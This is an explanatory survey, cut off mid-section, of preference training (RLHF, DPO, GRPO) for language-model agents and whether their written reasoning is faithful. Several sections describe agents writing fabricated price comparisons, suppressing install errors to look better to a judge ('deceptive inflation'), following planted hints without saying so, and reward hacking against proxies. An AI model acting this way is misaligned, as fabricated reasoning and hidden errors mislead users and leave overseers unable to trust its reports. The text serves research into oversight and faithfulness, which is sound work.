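# Preference training for faithful reasoning and long-horizon planning in language-model agents

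## Agent loops, preference training and the meaning of faithful reasoning

A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The program gives the model a goal, and the model writes reasoning and names an action. The program then carries out the action, such as a web search, a file edit or a purchase, and returns the result as text. This cycle repeats until the task ends or the budget runs out. In preference training, people or other models pick the better of two outputs from such a model, and an algorithm then makes outputs of the better kind more probable. Most of today's chat assistants went through some version of this training.

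Preference training would ideally make agents succeed at long tasks and make the reasoning they write the reasoning that drives their actions. Whether it can do both is an open question. Much of the difficulty arises because whoever compares two outputs sees only text and actions, and so will tend to favour a convincing account of a choice even when it differs from the true one.

### The agent loop

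An agent loop is a program that repeatedly calls a model, carries out the actions it chooses and feeds back the results. AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released as open-source software on 30 March 2023, made the idea popular. It usually ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. AutoGPT's engineering is now outdated, but it remains a good example because its prompt labelled each part of the cycle separately.

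One developer recovered that prompt and spent a night running it through GPT-4 by hand. The resulting post on OpenAI's forum, *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, describes an agent whose only goal is to write a short story about flowers. The prompt contains the agent's role, its goal, some constraints and twenty numbered commands, including searching Google, writing to a file, starting another agent, sending a tweet, doing nothing and declaring the task complete. The model replies in a fixed format, giving a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan, self-criticism, a summary for the user and finally a single command.

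In the first cycle, the plan had seven steps, from researching flowers to tweeting the finished story. The self-criticism was a warning against plagiarism and cliché. The command was a Google search for types of flowers and their meanings. The program ran the search and got back the observation, a list of rose colours and their meanings. It saved the reply and the observation to memory, put them into the next prompt and requested the next command. In the second cycle, the plan no longer included its first step, and the command started another agent to propose story ideas. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), a copy from April of that year, shows that the program inserts the older memories it retrieves after the line "This reminds you of these events from your past".

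The text a model writes before an answer or an action is its trace, or chain of thought. A trajectory is the whole record of one task, with every trace, action and observation in order. In AutoGPT's format, the trace comes before the command. Because a language model generates text from left to right, its plan and criticism are already in its input when it writes the command. They can influence the choice, but the format doesn't guarantee that they will. The forum developer found that deleting the reasoning field caused problems, and doubted that the criticism field did anything useful. This was one person's informal test, but removing part of the text and checking whether the behaviour changes is the right sort of experiment.

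AutoGPT-style agents did not do very well when *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested them on WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. The agent reads a request and has to buy an item that matches it on product, attributes, options and price. Using GPT-4, it succeeded on 12 of 50 requests (24%), while a rule that always buys the first search result succeeded on 3 (6%). These counts are too small for the exact ratio to mean much. But on the benchmark's graded score the two nearly tied, at 46.1 and 44.6, because the rule always buys something while the agent bought in only 68% of cases. Yang and colleagues point out that a real shopper may prefer no purchase to a wrong one. Developers need to define success before training starts, because training on these two scores would produce rather different agents.

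Agents now complete much longer tasks. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon from the evaluation organisation METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs for it, and an agent's 50% time horizon as the length at which a fitted curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the capabilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its own agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depended heavily on the kind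 of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) measures a task's length by the number of decisions and actions it requires, rather than by human hours. It separates the agent, meaning the model and its prompting, from the harness, the surrounding software that runs tools, stores memories and recovers from errors. The survey covers 1,547 papers and repeatedly finds that the harness limits how long a task the system can finish. Preference training changes the model but not the harness, so it cannot fix some failures on long tasks.

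In aggregate, the written reasoning very probably contributes to these results. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to estimate the 50% time horizon of models that must answer without writing any reasoning. For frontier models such as GPT-5.5, that horizon is about three minutes, measured by how long the questions take a person. METR's estimate for the older GPT-5, working as an agent, is around 2 hours and 17 minutes. The tasks differ and METR's agents also have tools, so the ratio of the two numbers is not meaningful, but a gap this large would be hard to explain if the written reasoning contributed nothing.

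The safety interest in such agents comes from the hope that a human or automated monitor could inspect and edit plans and memories written in ordinary language. The forum LessWrong describes this hope in its topic page on AutoGPT-style systems, along with two worries, that the language's real meaning may be opaque and that messages may be hidden inside innocent text. A more mundane failure is also possible, in which the trace is in clear English but does not give the real reason the agent acted.

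### From a comparison to a trained model

Preference training begins with a prompt $x$ and two outputs, which can be answers, traces, single steps or whole trajectories. A human or model judge reads both and picks a winner $y_w$ over a loser $y_l$. When people do the judging, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Comparing behaviour is older than comparing chat replies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which looked better. About 900 such judgements were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The robot wrote no reasoning, so the judges compared only its behaviour.

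The next step turns choices into scores. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, assumes that each output has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of preferring one output depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the gap between two outputs' scores is zero, judges are equally likely to pick either one. A gap of 1.39 means judges pick the higher-scoring output 80% of the time. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the gap.

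A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a numerical output, that learns these scores. For each labelled pair, training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's. The reward model can then score outputs that no judge has compared.

The agent's model, written $\pi$ and usually called the policy, now trains against those scores. Its objective has two terms:

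$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new model gives more probability to outputs that the starting model would seldom have produced. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text close to what it was trained on. Far from that text, a policy can find bad outputs that score well. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.

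The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Some arithmetic shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write output A or output B, and judges prefer A 80% of the time, so that the gap is 1.39. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy writes A four times as often as B, which reproduces the judges' split. With $\beta = 0.5$ the odds are 16 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ they are about a million to one. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the direction is clear enough. A moderate taste among judges can become a near-certainty in the model.

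Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, removes the separate reward model. The trick is to solve the closed form for the score, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels, and the preference labels can train the policy $\pi_\theta$ directly:

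$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser, even if both become less probable. For an agent's trajectory, the probabilities cover only the text the model wrote, because the observations came from the environment. Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through the derivation and the common pitfalls.

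Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, returns to numerical scores and compares groups of attempts instead of pairs. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an agent tries a shopping task eight times and buys the right item three times, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.375, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. Training then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the successful attempts and lowers it for the failed ones, with limits on the size of each update and usually a KL penalty. In the basic version, every word of an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a false sentence in a successful attempt as much as the search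 that found the item.

Often, people don't judge the model's outputs themselves. In 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* had a model choose between two replies according to written principles, and used those choices to train the reward model for harmlessness. For mathematics and code, developers often use an automatic check that compares the final answer with a known one or runs a set of tests. People still write the principles and the tests. A model judge can read the reasoning trace if it is included in the input, whereas a test suite ignores it.

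An outcome reward scores only the final result, while process rewards score individual steps of a trace or trajectory. Chen and colleagues report that outcome-only signals become less informative as tasks grow longer. GRPO illustrates one reason. If all eight attempts at a hard task fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Process rewards help with credit assignment, which means working out which steps caused the success or failure, but they require a person or an automated method to judge what makes a step good.

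### Correct, faithful, plausible, legible

Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest laptop with 16 GB of memory and at least 512 GB of storage. The first search result is a sponsored listing from shop A, at 749 euros. The agent clicks on it and opens nothing else. Before buying the laptop, it writes a comparison of five shops, with a price for each, and concludes that shop A is the cheapest.

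If shop A really is the cheapest, the purchase is correct. The trace is also legible, meaning that a reader can follow it, and plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader. But it is not faithful, because a faithful trace reflects the computation or considerations that actually produced the action, and the agent chose shop A because its listing was at the top of the page. An intervention test can reveal this by changing the prompt or part of the trace and checking whether the answer changes as a faithful trace would imply. For example, a tester could put an 829-euro laptop in the sponsored slot, with shop A's offer further down. If the agent buys the more expensive laptop and its five-shop comparison now favours that laptop, the comparison did not determine the choice.

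A careful judge with the full trajectory could catch this agent without a rerun, because four of the five shops' pages never appear in the record. It is harder to catch an agent that opens all five pages and copies the prices accurately, but would have bought the first option regardless of price. Its comparison matches the record, so the judge cannot tell from rereading it that the prices had no effect on the choice.

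A second agent on the same errand checks five shops and finds a laptop at shop C for 699 euros. The page lists "up to 16 GB" of memory, but the laptop ships with 8. The agent writes in its trace that it should buy from shop C because the laptop there has 16 GB and the lowest price. If shop C had charged 799 euros, the agent would have bought from shop A. Its trace is faithful even though it bought the wrong laptop. It earns no outcome reward, but it is more useful than the first agent to anyone who wants to repair it, because the mistake is visible in the trace and comes from one misread line.

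The properties come apart in other ways too:

| What the agent does and writes | Correct purchase | Faithful | Plausible | Legible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the sponsored result, writes a five-shop comparison | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Compares five shops, misreads the memory at shop C | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Takes the sponsored result, writes "took the first match, did not check other shops" | yes | yes | no | yes |
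| Compares five shops in private shorthand that tracks the real comparison | yes | yes | no | no |

The correctness of a purchase depends on the market, while the plausibility and legibility of the trace depend on the reader. An expert shopper may object to a comparison that satisfies everyone else. Faithfulness depends on what happened inside the agent, and it comes in degrees. For example, an agent might compare prices properly, break a tie in favour of the sponsored listing and mention only the prices. Everything it wrote would be true and relevant, but it would have left out one of the reasons for its choice.

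### Two aims and one reward

There is a reasonable argument that a single outcome reward could serve both aims, faithful traces and success on long tasks. If long tasks are too hard to do without written reasoning, an agent that succeeds must be using what it writes, so rewarding success will favour traces that the agent uses. The three-minute figure for models without a trace lends this argument some support.

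The argument holds only to the extent that shortcuts fail. If the cheapest laptop usually sits in the sponsored slot in the training shops, an outcome reward teaches the agent to click on the first result, whatever it writes in its price comparison. The agent has to compare prices somehow if the sponsored slot is usually a bad deal, and writing them down is an obvious way to do it. So the design of the training tasks matters a good deal, possibly as much as the choice between DPO and GRPO. Even in a well-designed shop, comparing five prices is simple enough that the model might do it without writing them down, and a long task contains many such small comparisons.

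Asking judges to reward good reasoning doesn't obviously fix this. The first and third rows of the table show the same purchase, but in one trace the agent gives a neat comparison and in the other it admits that it never looked elsewhere. A judge who cannot check what happened will probably prefer the comparison. If 80% of judges do, then by the arithmetic above with $\beta = 0.5$, a model that began by writing the two equally often will move toward 16 fabricated comparisons for every admission. Adding the judge's score to the outcome reward doesn't change this, because the outcome term is the same for both traces and cancels.

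The judge could have better information, such as the page log or the result of swapping the listings. The fabricated comparison loses if the judge has the log, and the accurate comparison that never influenced the purchase also loses if the judge has the swap result. But swapping the listings is an experiment on the agent, and it requires at least one extra run for each reason that somebody wants to check.

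## What a preference label can and cannot reveal about reasoning

Most preference training omits extra runs because they are expensive. A judge reads the record once and picks a winner. Developers can still choose what the judge rates, and one long-standing suggestion is to rate the reasoning steps instead of the final result.

### The case for rewarding the process

In April 2022 the research organisation Ought published an influential argument for this, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which places machine learning systems on a spectrum. Developers optimise an outcome-based system end to end and supervise only its final results. For a process-based system, they break the task into parts that people understand and supervise the reasoning steps directly. According to *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cited Ought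 when he discussed the idea but says he got it mainly from Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 backflip experiment.

Ought gives two reasons. The first is that some important tasks have no outcome to train on, or none that arrives in time, as with a thirty-year forecast. But people do trust some things they have never seen work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to deploy correctly, even though they had no earlier fleet of such telescopes to learn from, because they understood the plan and the modules. The second reason is that outcome measures are proxies. A capable enough system will find ways to score well on the proxy without doing what people wanted, for example by tampering with the sensors. Ought hopes there would be less room for this in a system where people understand the role of every component.

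Both reasons apply to agents on long tasks. A single label on a 300-step run gives very little information about step 40, but a judge can often tell whether it was sensible to open a second shop's page at that point. Ought's condition is that the long task must break down into short tasks that each make sense alone. In its example, a literature review on iron supplements, the system finds candidate papers, asks of each one whether it was a randomised trial and whether its population was similar enough, drops the papers that fail and combines the rest. If a separate model call handles each part and receives only the text of the earlier parts, any information it uses from those parts must be in that text. An ordinary agent loop doesn't guarantee this, because the model that reads the price comparison usually has the shop pages in its input too.

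Ought acknowledged its doubts, which were that end-to-end training can nearly always improve a system on any one metric, and that the system's components gradually lose their separate meaning in the process. Vision and language processing had both started with structured systems and then abandoned them. The automatic checks that developers now use for mathematics and code are outcome rewards, so the pressure toward end-to-end training that Ought described remains.

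Developers who hope to monitor an agent's written plans could also train it toward reasoning they approve of, but they first need a test of whether the text is the agent's real reasoning, and then a model that passes it. If they train on approval before that, the model may learn to write what people approve of without reasoning that way.

Even when the ratings are accurate, an agent that learns from ratings of its steps may come to pursue highly rated steps and treat the user's goal as secondary. The two usually coincide in training, but they differ when a diligent-looking step doesn't help, for example when one discounted laptop is left in stock and the agent opens a sixth shop to make its comparison more thorough. A newer name for process supervision, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), describes the trade-off quite well. The agent optimises for approval of its current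 step, and the supervisor has to look ahead. Such an agent gets no reward for gaming a distant outcome, but its plans are only as far-sighted as the supervisor's approval.

This objection is a conjecture about how training generalises, and a version of it applies to outcome rewards, since an agent trained on them can also learn to pursue the score. Still, high step ratings are weak evidence that an agent pursues the user's goal. Treating them as evidence of faithful reasoning raises a separate problem, which is easier to prove.

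### Two models that write the same text

Given an input $x$, an agent's internal computation $h$ produces a trace $z$ and an action $a$. A reward model's score, $r(x,z,a)$, does not take $h$ as an input because the model is trained to imitate the choices of judges who never saw $h$.

Now take two shopping models, and suppose that the first listing happens to be the cheapest in every training shop. In model 1, the written comparison determines the purchase. Model 2 is the earlier agent that writes an accurate comparison but would buy the first listing regardless. On the training prompts, both produce the same texts and purchases with the same probabilities, so that $\pi_1(z,a \mid x) = \pi_2(z,a \mid x)$. It follows that

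$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\big[r(x,z,a)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}\big[r(x,z,a)\big]$$

The KL penalty is also equal for the two models, because it depends only on the probabilities of outputs. The DPO loss is equal too, because it depends only on these probabilities and the labels. Every training objective introduced so far therefore gives the two models the same value, and neither more labels nor more careful judges will distinguish them. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that the data would look the same whichever of the two explanations were true.

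Reading a trace against the record can still sometimes show that it is unfaithful, but cannot confirm that it is faithful. The first agent's trace could be refuted this way because the agent never opened the shop pages. If the first listing is overpriced in some training shops, model 2's unfaithfulness will also be visible there, when the model buys the wrong laptop or writes a false comparison.

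*Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) prompts a model to mark each step of a reasoning trace as faithful if the sentence accurately reflects the internal reasoning. The labelling model sees the question, the correct answer, the predicted answer and the trace, but has no access to the internal reasoning. The prompt sensibly allows "uncertain" for steps that can't be judged from the text alone, yet it requires a yes-or-no overall verdict.

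Labels can indicate whether a model relies on its written reasoning if someone intervenes on the model. Suppose a model gets the prompt 3 + 4 × 2, writes 3 + 8 and answers 11. It may have computed the answer from the written step or directly from the prompt. A tester changes the step to 3 + 9 and lets the model finish. The answer will be 12 if the model relies on the step and 11 if it ignores it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) formalizes this contrast. In perfect stepwise reasoning the answer depends only on the written expression, and in perfect skip-step reasoning it depends only on the prompt.

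Ordinary outputs show $\pi(a \mid x,z)$ only for traces that the model writes. Editing the trace to $z'$ shows $\pi(a \mid x,z')$, which can differ between two models whose ordinary outputs match. A reward that also takes the result of the edit as input can therefore score them differently. Swapping the listings is enough to distinguish the shopping models.

The reward has to depend on the test result. Suppose judges see the test results when they label, but the reward model trained on their labels receives only text. If a certain tidy comparison passes the test half the time, the reward model can learn only one score for it, between the scores that the faithful and unfaithful versions should get. The kind of edit also matters. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that if a policy is rewarded for depending on its trace, it can raise that reward by depending on whether a trace is present, regardless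 of what the trace contains.

Researchers can also use their access to the model itself, which a text-only judge doesn't have. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares how content develops across a model's layers with how it develops in the written trace, on the hypothesis that faithful and unfaithful reasoning follow different paths. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) changes the structure of training, without changing the reward, so that a shortcut has to pass through the trace, where a reader can see it.

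### What happens when judges prefer the tidy trace

If a judge scored faithful and unfaithful traces equally, training on its labels would at least not make reasoning less faithful. But the two kinds of trace often differ in their text, so the label depends partly on which text the judge prefers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) uses the term "faithfulness bias" for a reward model's tendency to favour plausible explanations over faithful ones. The paper treats this as different in kind from the better-known biases toward longer answers or toward whichever answer comes first. Developers can in principle correct those biases with a better-designed reward, but a reward model that is given only text lacks the information needed to correct faithfulness bias.

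Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured the bias. They planted cues in prompts and collected responses in which the cue had changed the model's answer. Some responses admitted the cue's influence, and the unfaithful ones didn't. The researchers had no access to the reward models that developers had used in training, so they used GPT-4o as a stand-in. It scored the unfaithful response higher 63% of the time for a Gemini reasoning model and 71% of the time for a Qwen one. A plain preference for shorter responses favoured the unfaithful response 69% of the time for Gemini, 73% for DeepSeek and 82% for Qwen, probably in part because an admission makes a response longer.

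These numbers cover one narrow kind of unfaithfulness, and a stand-in may behave differently from a developer's own reward model. The first result might also have a legitimate reason, since a response that openly defers to a cue does contain worse reasoning, and a judge of reasoning quality might mark it down for that. Training would still push the model to hide the cue, because hiding it earns the higher score.

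Some more invented numbers show what such a taste does when unfaithful traces start out in the minority. Suppose an agent currently writes a tidy but unfaithful trace 20% of the time and a faithful, untidy one 80% of the time. Both lead to the same purchase. Judges prefer the tidy trace in 70% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap is

$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

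The closed form for the best policy multiplies the starting odds by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ that factor is $(0.7/0.3)^2 \approx 5.4$, so

$$\text{odds} = \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 5.4 \approx 1.36, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{1.36}{2.36} \approx 58\%$$

The unfaithful trace was in the minority and is now the usual one, although no judge ever chose unfaithfulness as such.

An outcome reward can outweigh the judges' preference when the shortcut fails. Suppose the unfaithful trace now ends with the purchase of the wrong laptop, and the correct purchase earns one extra point. The gap becomes $0.85 - 1 = -0.15$, and the share of unfaithful traces falls to about 16%.

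As Pan and colleagues describe it, *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by adding causal attributions, which are estimates of what influenced the answer, to the reward model's input. The reward model can then detect when an explanation disagrees with the attributions. This helps for the same reason as before, because the score no longer depends on text alone.

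### Judges who see only part of what happened

So far the judge has seen the complete record but not the model's internal computation. Judges of real agents often miss much of the record too. For example, a user who clicks thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer usually hasn't seen the web pages the chatbot read. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what RLHF does when the judge sees only part of the record.

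In their model, the agent sees the full state of its environment, while the judge sees only observations, such as a terminal log. The judge forms a belief about what probably happened and compares trajectories by their expected value under that belief, again with Bradley-Terry noise. The training algorithm assumes the judge saw the full state. If each state always produces the same observation and comparisons are unlimited, RLHF's optimal policy is the one that looks best to the judge on average. Lang and colleagues write $J_{\text{obs}}$ for how good a policy looks to the judge and $J$ for how good it is.

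The main example is an agent that installs Nvidia's drivers and then CUDA, its toolkit for computing on graphics cards. The agent can suppress error messages. The following numbers are invented. A successful install is worth 5, skipping the install 0, a failure with a visible error −1, and a failure with a hidden error −4. The hidden failure is worse because the user carries on with a broken system. Half of all installs fail. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the install either failed with a hidden error or was skipped. The judge thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so it values the log at −0.4.

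| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and leaves errors visible | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Skips the install | 0 | −0.4 |

Training on these judgements teaches the agent to hide errors. The judge would prefer the honest install only if it assigned a probability above 25% to a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues derived such a threshold for their own version, and it matched the behaviour of agents trained with a simulated judge.

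They call this failure deceptive inflation. The policy increases the average amount by which the judge overestimates it, and looks better as a result. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive. In the second failure, overjustification, the policy reduces the amount by which the judge underestimates it, but doing so makes the real result worse. A doctoral student overjustifies by spending the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week.

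Their theorem states that if the best-looking policy is not truly optimal, and the truly best policy is not among the best-looking, then the former must show at least one of these failures relative to the latter. The reason is short. Let $\bar{E}^+$ be a policy's average overestimation and $\bar{E}^-$ its average underestimation. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

The best-looking policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so its $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be higher. This means that overestimation ($\bar{E}^+$) went up, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimation ($\bar{E}^-$) went down, which is overjustification. In the table, overestimation rises from 0 to 1.8.

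Another example suggests that giving judges the right level of suspicion isn't enough. The agent has to install NumPy, a Python library, and by default a successful install prints nothing. If the judge tends to read silence as a skipped install, the agent learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want, but if the judge tends to assume the install succeeded, the agent learns to skip it. Either way, the agent doesn't learn to install the library quietly, which is what the user wanted.

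A judge who knew exactly how often the agent took each action, and reasoned perfectly from that, would cause no such distortion, but training changes these frequencies. At first, a judge might correctly estimate that 10% of empty logs hide a failure. Once the agent always installs and always hides its errors, every empty log hides a failure, but a reward model that learned from the old judgements still scores an empty log at −0.4 instead of −4.

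Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm information about what the judge could see and would believe. In four small test settings, ordinary RLHF never found the truly best policy. The corrected version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the comparisons did not contain enough information. This is the same identification problem as before, except that the hidden step is a command instead of a computation. A successful CUDA install leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparisons can determine only an average value for the two cases.

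Several of the assumptions favor RLHF, including unlimited data and a judge with fixed values and consistent beliefs. The analysis also extends to DPO. But the theorem doesn't estimate how often the best-looking and best policies differ in practice, and it concerns the state of the world, not the truth of a trace. Observations in the model depend only on the environment, so it doesn't cover an agent that reports on its own work. Applying the argument to faithfulness requires treating the internal computation as part of the hidden state and assuming that the judge values faithful reasoning. A fabricated comparison is then a kind of deceptive inflation, and a faithful trace padded with needless double-checks is overjustification.

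### Could honest writing pay for itself?

*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a proposal posted online, tries to benefit from using judges that can't see a model's internal states. An assistant model works on a problem and gets a reward only if it solves it. The judges, which are separate models, then read the trace, divide it into steps and work out which steps contributed. Training uses only the parts on which they agree. One variant rewards only the words in useful steps. Another uses the judges' analysis to edit the trace, for instance by replacing a dead end with a sentence on why to avoid it, and trains the assistant on the edited version.

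A reviewer can credit only what the assistant wrote. If the trace includes the decisive idea, training reinforces it and the assistant gets better at similar problems, but if that idea stayed internal, the wrong sentences get the credit and the assistant learns less. The argument is that writing down the real reasoning should become more common over many rounds because it leads to faster improvement, without anyone needing to reward faithfulness directly.

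The proposal addresses the concern about persuasive traces well. The outcome fixes the total reward before any reviewer reads the trace, so persuading the reviewer can only move reward from one sentence to another. In the worked example, the unfaithful share grew because the judges gave one trace a higher total based on their taste. With equal totals, the gap is zero and the unfaithful share stays at 20%.

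However, the first variant as described doesn't keep the total reward fixed. If every word in a useful step gets a reward, a trace with forty useful-looking sentences gets more reward than a trace with four, and the assistant will learn to pad. Dividing a fixed sum among the credited words would solve that, but how the sum is divided would still matter, because training makes the credited sentences more likely. Suppose a successful trace contains both "the first listing looks fine" and a five-shop comparison that had no effect. If the reviewer credits the comparison, the assistant will write more comparisons and, relative to them, fewer admissions that it settled for the first listing.

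The argument depends on the assumption that misplaced credit holds back unfaithful writing in particular. The reviewer gives the same credit to the same text whichever shopping model wrote it, so any difference has to come from what the assistant learns afterwards. If success depends on what the assistant writes, training should help only when it reinforces the sentences that contributed to that success. But if the useful computation is internal and the final answer also gets some of the reward, training strengthens that computation directly, and the assistant can improve while its trace still contributes nothing to the answer. A skill that the assistant picked up from faithful traces may even help it on problems where it writes unfaithful ones.

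The post partly concedes this, predicting no gain in faithfulness on any problems where pattern matching followed by rationalisation is more efficient. It expresses the hope that the dangerous cases need real deliberation. A plan too complicated to form without writing may need it, but a preference for the first search result is less likely to.

The post describes the idea as theoretical, with a first test planned on mathematics problems, and nobody appears to have published an experiment on it. Researchers have tested related methods of credit assignment. *InT* (2026) has a model propose single-step corrections to its own failed reasoning, so that training doesn't treat the good steps before a mistake like the mistake itself. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses a detector to check each sentence of the trace. When the final answer is correct, each word receives its sentence's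 score. When the answer is wrong, every word gets the same reward. Because the detector reads sentences, much as the proposed reviewers would, it can still reward a false sentence that reads well.

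## Tests of whether written reasoning drives the answer

Researchers have four main ways to test whether a model uses the reasoning it writes. They plant a hint in the prompt, cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake into it, or examine the model's internal activity while it writes. These tests often give conflicting results for the same piece of reasoning because each detects a different failure.

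### Hints planted in the prompt

Miles Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in 2023. Their prompts included worked multiple-choice examples, and in one version the answer to every example was (A). Models then chose (A) more often on the real question, but their traces never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for the choice. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this design roughly holds the reasoning constant. The change in answers therefore suggests that something besides the written reasoning influenced them.

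Later versions follow a fixed procedure, which Zaman and Srivastava (2025) formalize in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. The tester asks the model a question and records its answer, say (C), then picks another option at random, say (A), and asks again with an extra line claiming that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (A). Only the cases in which the model switches to (A) count. A judge model reads the reasoning traces for these cases and scores each one 1 if it mentions the hint in substance and 0 if it doesn't. With three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the switched answers had traces that didn't mention the hint.

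Other models do much better. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* used graduate-level science questions from the GPQA dataset, with hints included, and four frontier models as judges. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models six kinds of hint, from a user's own guess to leaked grading code, and found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it. Anthropic later wrote in system cards that its newer models rarely used such hints, so the test had stopped being informative. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked this in *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on* by rerunning the six hints on thirty models. Every model still followed hints, though less often when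 the hint was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed a wrong hint on 24% of eligible questions even when it was only a black square beside one option. The newest GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow a wrong hint, and they rarely mentioned it. However, Redwood could read only summaries of their reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap was an artefact, because a tester can give a correct hint only on a question that the model got wrong, and models sometimes solve such a question on a second try without help. When Redwood dropped every question that a model solved at least once in five tries without a hint, the gap fell to 19 points. The remaining gap is a problem for outcome rewards, which reinforce correct answers, because models are less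 likely to admit using a hint when it leads to a correct answer.

Whether a trace counts as faithful also depends on which model judges it. In one of Redwood's examples, DeepSeek-R1 considered what a hospital should do when a competent patient refuses insulin. In its trace, R1 repeatedly favoured respecting the refusal, noted that the leaked grading code accepted a different option (asking a court to appoint a guardian), and ended by choosing to respect the refusal. It then answered that the hospital should seek a guardian, and gave a paragraph of reasons that didn't mention the grading code. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the reasoning faithful because it mentioned the grading code and, in the judge's view, depended on it. Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful because R1 had argued in the trace against using the code. Redwood couldn't reproduce the original study's figures for R1, and suspects that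 the choice of judge explains part of the difference.

In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer in 67 to 76% of cases despite a planted misleading hint, and many didn't mention the hint in those cases. The study counts these omissions as hidden unfaithfulness. That seems too strict, since a hint that didn't affect the answer isn't one of the reasons for it.

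### When a hint works through the trace

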